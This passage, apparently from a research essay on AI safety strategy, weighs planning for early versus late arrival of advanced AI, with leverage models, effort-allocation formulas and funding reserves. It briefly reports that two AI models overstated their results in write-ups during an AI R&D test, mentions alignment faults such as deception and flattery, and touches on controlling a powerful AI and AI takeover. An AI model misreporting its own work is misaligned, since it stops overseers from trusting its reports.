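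Some long-term research gains almost nothing from work aimed at short timelines. For example, an expert in testing models for hacking skills would need years of mathematical training to contribute to agent foundations. Forethought accepts that people cannot put off all long-timeline work without some loss.

#### Universities and governments

Universities and governments already pay for slow work, so it matters less if philanthropists stop funding it. University groups account for about 130 of the 620 people in the 2025 staff list, and most of these groups routinely train doctoral students. A professor with a permanent post can wait longer for a result than an organisation funded by two-year grants. But the university groups on the list mostly study current language models or related systems, so they do more to maintain the supply of trained researchers than to sustain theoretical work.

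The UK government supports some theory through UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. *Learning Theory*, which is part of the project, concerns how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. Coefficient Giving's $10 million for an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety is about 80 times the public funding that the 2024 review found for the learning-theoretic agenda. The money may go to different questions, but it suggests that short timelines have not stopped the largest funder from supporting mathematics.

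Most of the Chinese AI safety community would also survive a loss of Western interest. The staff lists include a group of ten at Peking University and about 35 people at Chinese governance organisations, and a commenter suggested checking Chinese research institutes first for omissions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes the academic scene in China as growing, though it says Chinese AI companies often make no attempt at safety. Western funders could still neglect contact between the Chinese and Western communities, which a future agreement would need.

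### Whether AI could make up the lost time

If AI agents could do ten years of alignment research in one, postponing that research would do much less harm. Two tests from 2026 suggest that their ability to do this depends on whether somebody can measure success.

In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. Each fault had a score, so the agents could try an idea and see whether the score improved. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Work of this kind no longer needs a long head start, at least on small models and faults that people have already defined.

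Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on a task closer to invention. Each had to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

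Even that task had a score, but agent foundations often does not, because much of the work is finding the right definition of a goal or an agent, and a computer cannot check whether a definition is right. AI can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, so it could do a great deal for the theory once somebody had stated the theorems worth proving. The commenter who drafted the open letter to MIRI saw this as a reason to continue, because if AI systems could soon do large amounts of research, people would need well-developed questions to give them.

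AI would shorten other slow projects much less, because most of the time they take is not spent thinking. A model can draft a treaty in an afternoon, but governments still have to trust one another's inspectors and parliaments have to ratify the text. A junior candidate has to wait for the next election. Doctoral students might learn faster with an AI tutor, though it is unclear how much research judgement they could acquire without doing some research.

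### The hardest work to restart

Evaluations are the easiest work to resume after a gap, because labs and security companies employ people with the necessary skills and there is always a new model to test. Missing an election sets a political movement back two or four years. Treaty drafts can be set aside and used later, and foreign ministries employ diplomats however AI develops.

Theoretical alignment research would be the hardest to restart. It depends on about a dozen people at a few small organisations, and no company needs their particular knowledge, so a funder who returned in 2031 would probably find them in other careers. At the field's recent growth rate, those 12 people would become 31 over five years. With a five-year funding gap, the field would lose the work they would have done and most of the people able to teach new recruits.

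Written records preserve only part of what such a group knows. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons agency found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a material used in warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Recovering the process took years, even with old samples and a clear test of success. Theorists starting again in 2031 would have neither. They could read the old papers, but there might be nobody to tell them which ideas had already failed, or why.

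## How does this mistake compare with planning for a late arrival?

If people plan for AI to come early and it comes late, they may be left with leases they can't pay, ministers who distrust them and a group of theorists that has broken up. The opposite mistake is to plan for a late date and have AI come early. Even people who plan for the right date give something up. In the table, "early" means by about 2030 and "late" means 2035 or after.

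| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for early | Safeguards exist, though people built them in haste. Dropping slow work cost little | Money, careers and credibility are lost, and so is the slow work nobody kept up. Organisations and general skills remain |
| Plan for late | Tests, controls and emergency plans are not ready. Students are still in training, and foundations hold money they cannot use in time | Slow work has paid off, though some of it rested on wrong guesses about the technology. Harm from the AI of the 2020s got too little attention |

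Judging by what they have published, most governments are nearer the bottom row, and many funders of AI safety are nearer the top one.

An early arrival that nobody prepared for seems to be the worst outcome, because a catastrophe might be permanent, but planning for a late arrival is responsible only for the harm that better planning would have prevented. If an early start would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, planning for a late date added two percentage points of risk. If AI came late, ten years of slow work might cut the risk by as much, and planning for an early date would give up that reduction. The two mistakes would then be equally bad. The comparison therefore depends on how likely each case is and on leverage, meaning how much difference one more unit of money or effort makes in each.

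Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated the effect of both mistakes for a funder of work on AI risk, using one forecast with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast, and then switched to the best spending plan for the earlier one, raised the chance of success by 40%. The opposite correction raised it by 20%. On these figures, wrongly planning for a late date did about twice as much harm as wrongly planning for an early one.

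The order reversed when Cook assumed that making AI safe is hard. The largest gains then went to funders who had been wrongly confident of an early date, probably because a hard problem needs years of accumulated research and they had spent their money too soon to pay for it. His model has about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. In the earlier paper introducing the model, he wrote that he had thought about each one for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more."

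### The case for planning early

In 2015 most people who worked on AI risk thought that AI would probably come late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that they might still be doing too little about the early case, which he defined as AI within 20 years. Many people will have a chance to work on a risk that is 50 years away, but only those already working can do anything about one that comes soon. He compared the value of a little extra work on each case by multiplying three ratios:

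value of early work ÷ value of late work = (how likely early is, relative to late) × (how relevant today's work is to early, relative to late) × (total effort late will get ÷ total effort early will get).

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early case was worth roughly three times as much, even though that case was only about a fifth as likely. The result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which individual guesses ran from 1.4 to 30. That range would move the product from about a half to about ten.

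Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work in proportion, year after year. A boost to the late case then carries through to all later work, however long the wait, and work on that case came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

Another argument for planning for an early arrival is that such an arrival may be more dangerous. Weaker, trusted systems can help control a powerful AI by checking its work and hardening computer networks against it. If capabilities jump within months, those weaker systems soon fall too far behind to be useful, and officials have less time to react.

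Planning for an early arrival also leaves time to adjust. If AI has not arrived by 2031, people can start planning for a later arrival then, but someone who planned for 2040 cannot go back to 2027 to prepare for an earlier one.

#### Weighting the years by leverage

In June 2026, Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, written by a Coefficient Giving staff member, proposed weighting each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it, and then by leverage. Its importance weights come from Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by March 2031 but put much of the importance later, since people will still have to decide how to use such AI once it exists.

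| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The writer applied these weights to a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make its holder 40% more effective until 2036. The degree is worth taking only if the leverage multipliers are left out. Without them, the student gives up the 15% of importance that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036, which is 18%. The degree stops being worthwhile once a year's work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times a year's work afterwards, so very little leverage is enough to change the answer.

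Greenblatt argues for a multiplier above one because few people are working on the early case, and those who do can aim better, since they know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter. The figure of three is much less certain. Greenblatt adapted it from a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff, and said it could be totally wrong. It is probably also out of date, because the foundation's spending on AI safety has risen about sixfold since 2024, so the early case is less neglected than it was.

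Influence over the labs is another reason to hurry. Cook and Corlouer found cases in which a funder should spend fast even with a median timeline of 2050. In these cases, influence over AI developers fades quickly or soon becomes more expensive, and research is a poor substitute for it.

### Two replies

Forethought objects that arguments like these count only part of the benefit. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. How good that future would be also depends on when advanced AI arrives.

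The two writers estimated it separately, each multiplying the chances of avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people, avoiding other catastrophes such as war, leaving power with people whose values are good enough, and avoiding failures in how those people reflect and bargain with one another.

| AI research automated by the end of | First writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
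| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both think the future looks best if automation comes in 2035, 29% and 54% better than if it came in 2027. A sudden jump in AI's abilities would make it easier for a small group to seize power. But a long wait would give China more time to take the lead, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely there.

On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and officials can reduce the risk by more than that ratio in the early case, and should concentrate on it. It doubts that funders can, because there is not enough time to start projects that could use tens of billions of dollars well. It tentatively favours the 2045 case for work, such as preventing coups, that would make the future better once people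 have avoided a takeover.

The estimates are very rough. The writers call several of them illegible guesses and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on a different day. Their general point still holds, because counting only the reduction in risk leaves out something that may vary with the date. But the correction is modest, since dividing a leverage multiplier of three by 1.29 or 1.54 still leaves early work about twice as valuable.

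In *Broad Timelines*, also for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that everyone should spread their probability widely over arrival dates, because well-informed people differ by decades and nobody has good reason to think they are always the one who sees more clearly. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Even on an early forecast, planning only for the likeliest period would usually be a mistake. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms and found a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

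Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months but thought it less likely than a later date. *Broad Timelines* and the interview both came before the autumn's evidence. Someone who has since moved to a median of 2030 would reasonably put more into preparing for an early arrival than Ord recommends.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, another summary of the interview, says it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret. A person who just avoids the worst of the four outcomes ignores how likely each one is and how much a plan could change it.

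People who favour planning for an early arrival can accept everything Ord says about uncertainty. Multiplier cites him and also uses a spread of dates. They still disagree with him about leverage. Ord thinks the benefits of some slow projects are large enough to outweigh the chance of coming too late, and guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

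### How to divide the effort

Suppose people must split a fixed amount of effort between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make either one go well, and the difficulty could vary by a factor of a thousand. Cotton-Barratt thinks the returns to effort are then roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from one researcher to two would help about as much as going from 100 to 200.

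Let *p* be the chance that AI comes early, and *s* the stakes in the early case relative to the late one, so that *s* = 2 means the same improvement is worth twice as much there. If a share *x* of the effort goes to the early case, the expected gain is

*ps* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*), plus a constant.

The split is best when the last unit of effort does equal good in both cases, which happens when *ps*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). Solving for *x* gives

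*x* = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

Each case gets a share of the effort proportional to its probability times its stakes. If early and late arrival are equally likely and the stakes are twice as high in the early case, two thirds of the effort goes to the early case and one third to the late one.

| Chance of early arrival | Stakes if early, relative to late | Share for early arrival |
|---|---|---|
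| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.65 (the lower of Forethought's two ratios, with equal risk reduction) | 39% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 80% | 2 | 89% |

Even at an 80% chance of early arrival, about a ninth of the effort belongs to the late case.

Combining Multiplier's leverage figure with Forethought's correction gives some support for setting the stakes at two. That is probably too high, because part of the multiplier of three reflects neglect, which the logarithm already accounts for by making the first units of effort the most valuable.

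The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. These shares all assume even chances and twice the stakes in the early case.

| Effect of doubling the effort on one case | Share for early arrival |
|---|---|
| Doubles the good done | 100% |
| Adds 41% to the good done (a square root) | 80% |
| Adds 23%, Cook and Corlouer's guess for research | 73% |
| Adds a fixed amount (logarithmic) | 67% |
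| Halves the remaining harm | 59% |

The faster returns diminish, the closer the best split is to even. Putting everything into the case with the higher expected value is best only if returns do not diminish at all.

Problems with a threshold are an exception. If a safeguard takes at least 60 of 100 available units and is useless when half finished, an even split would fail in both cases, and it would be better to finish the safeguard that matters more. Cook and Corlouer similarly model success as an S-shaped curve because preparation may achieve almost nothing until it approaches the level needed.

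#### Effort that can wait

This calculation leaves out the work that people will do on the late case after 2030. If that later work equals half of today's total, the best plan is to put all of today's effort into the early case, because the late case will get its share afterwards. If it equals only a quarter, 83% of today's effort should go to the early case. This is the argument about time to adjust, and it is strong even with modest assumptions about future funding.

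The case for planning for an early arrival applies only to work that can wait. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) discusses serial depth, which matters when some steps have to follow others and adding people doesn't speed them up. For slow work like this, such as training researchers, the two-to-one split still holds. A funder who fully accepts the case for planning for an early arrival should therefore still pay for slow work now, and postpone only the late-arrival work that somebody could do quickly afterwards.

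### When everyone makes the same bet

A choice that makes sense for one funder can be bad if every funder makes it. Suppose ten funders have ten units of money each, and all of them split it evenly between early and late arrival. If the two cases are equally likely and the stakes are twice as high in the early one, the next unit does twice as much good there, so any one funder is right to move all its money to the early case. The total is then 55 units for the early case and 45 for the late one, and the next unit still does more good in the early case.

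After three funders have moved, the split is 65 to 35, close to the best one. If nine of the ten move, the early case has 95 units and the late case five. The next unit then does 9.5 times as much good in the late case. Each of the nine had a good argument for moving at the original split, but it no longer held once enough of the others had moved.

Anyone who quotes a leverage multiplier should therefore say how much effort others were devoting to each case when it was estimated. Because the value of more effort depends on how much has already been done, the same advice can be right for a government and wrong for a foundation. A government that has done almost nothing to prepare for an early arrival would gain a great deal from its first efforts, while a foundation whose peers are all preparing for an early arrival may gain more by preparing for a late one.

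The loss from an imperfect split is small near the best share and grows quickly towards the extremes. With logarithmic returns, if the best share for the early case is two thirds, splitting the money evenly is as bad as losing about 5% of the budget. Putting 90% into the early case is like losing 18%, and putting in 95% is like losing a third. Cook found something similar for spending schedules, where changing a funder's probabilities by less than ten percentage points made little or no difference. Funders therefore do not need to agree on the right share, as long as together they leave neither case nearly unfunded.

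Nobody has published a count of AI safety work by the arrival date it assumes. Ord suspects the field's balance is off, but Multiplier expresses uncertainty about whether it is far off. Without such a count, a funder cannot tell whether the field puts too much or too little of its work into planning for an early arrival.

### What the remedies would cost

Cotton-Barratt preferred separate efforts for early and late arrival over a single strategy for both. A foundation could give one team a fixed budget for arrival by 2030 and another a fixed budget for arrival after 2035, or two foundations could agree to take one case each. Individuals can also divide up this way. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026) points out that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, so they don't need to plan for the same date.

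If a field divides its teams between early and late arrival, one team's work will probably look wasted, and everyone involved knows this beforehand. Cotton-Barratt observed that people hate looking silly, and in 2015 he thought this put them off planning for early arrival. When most colleagues expect AI by 2030, it may put them off planning for a late one. Dividing a field also duplicates some staff and can leave a small team smaller than it needs to be. If foundations assume, without asking, that others are covering the neglected case, it could end up with no one working on it.

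**Commitments triggered by measured capability.** A funder or lab can promise now to act when AI passes a stated test, without having to agree on a year. As with laws of this kind, the promise does little harm if AI comes late. The hard part is setting the trigger early enough. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months and the response takes a year to prepare, the trigger has to be at an eighth of the dangerous length. A lower trigger causes more false alarms, and so does a noisy measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Somebody also has to pay for regular testing, and the organisation that made the promise should not be the only judge of whether AI has passed the test.

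Forecasters could publish a probability for each year and agree beforehand when and how to score it. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and what happened, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 would score 0.16 if it arrived and 0.36 if it didn't. A sceptic who gave 5% would score 0.90 if it arrived and almost zero if it didn't.

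One such question is very weak evidence of who forecasts well. A useful record needs dozens of questions, most of them about the next few months, and Todd's check of lab heads shows that scoring even vague ones takes a lot of work. Critics can also quote a bad score for years, which might tempt forecasters to stay close to one another's numbers. Asking for each number before showing anyone else's would reduce the copying. Small changes in probability barely affect the best plan, so the scores only need to be precise enough to be used to settle large disagreements, such as whether the chance is 20% or 80%.

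Money held in reserve can go to whichever case happens. Suppose that money spent in a rush, after a clear warning that AI is about to arrive, does half as much good as money spent earlier. With the same even chances and double stakes, a funder with 100 units does best by spending 33 on the early case now and keeping 67. If AI comes early, the 67 spent in a rush does as much good as 33 spent earlier, which brings the total to 67, the same as under the two-to-one split. If AI comes late, the funder has 67 for that case instead of 33.

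That calculation generously assumes that there will be a clear warning and that no slow work needs to start now. Cook and Corlouer also found large benefits from a warning. Compared with no warning, being able to spend 10% of the money over the six months before AI arrived raised their measure of success by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. But a reserve does nothing if the warning never comes or nobody believes it, and a funder has to pay people to keep emergency plans ready in the meantime.

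How the funder invests its reserve also matters. Forethought expects shares in today's leading AI companies to do best if AI comes early, and thinks a long wait makes it more likely that the shares will crash or that rivals will overtake the companies. A foundation that keeps its reserve in those shares would have the most money if AI comes early, when money is hardest to spend well, and the least if AI comes late, when it needs the reserve. Moving the reserve into a broader mix of investments would fix this, but the foundation would give up the gains those shares would make if AI came early.
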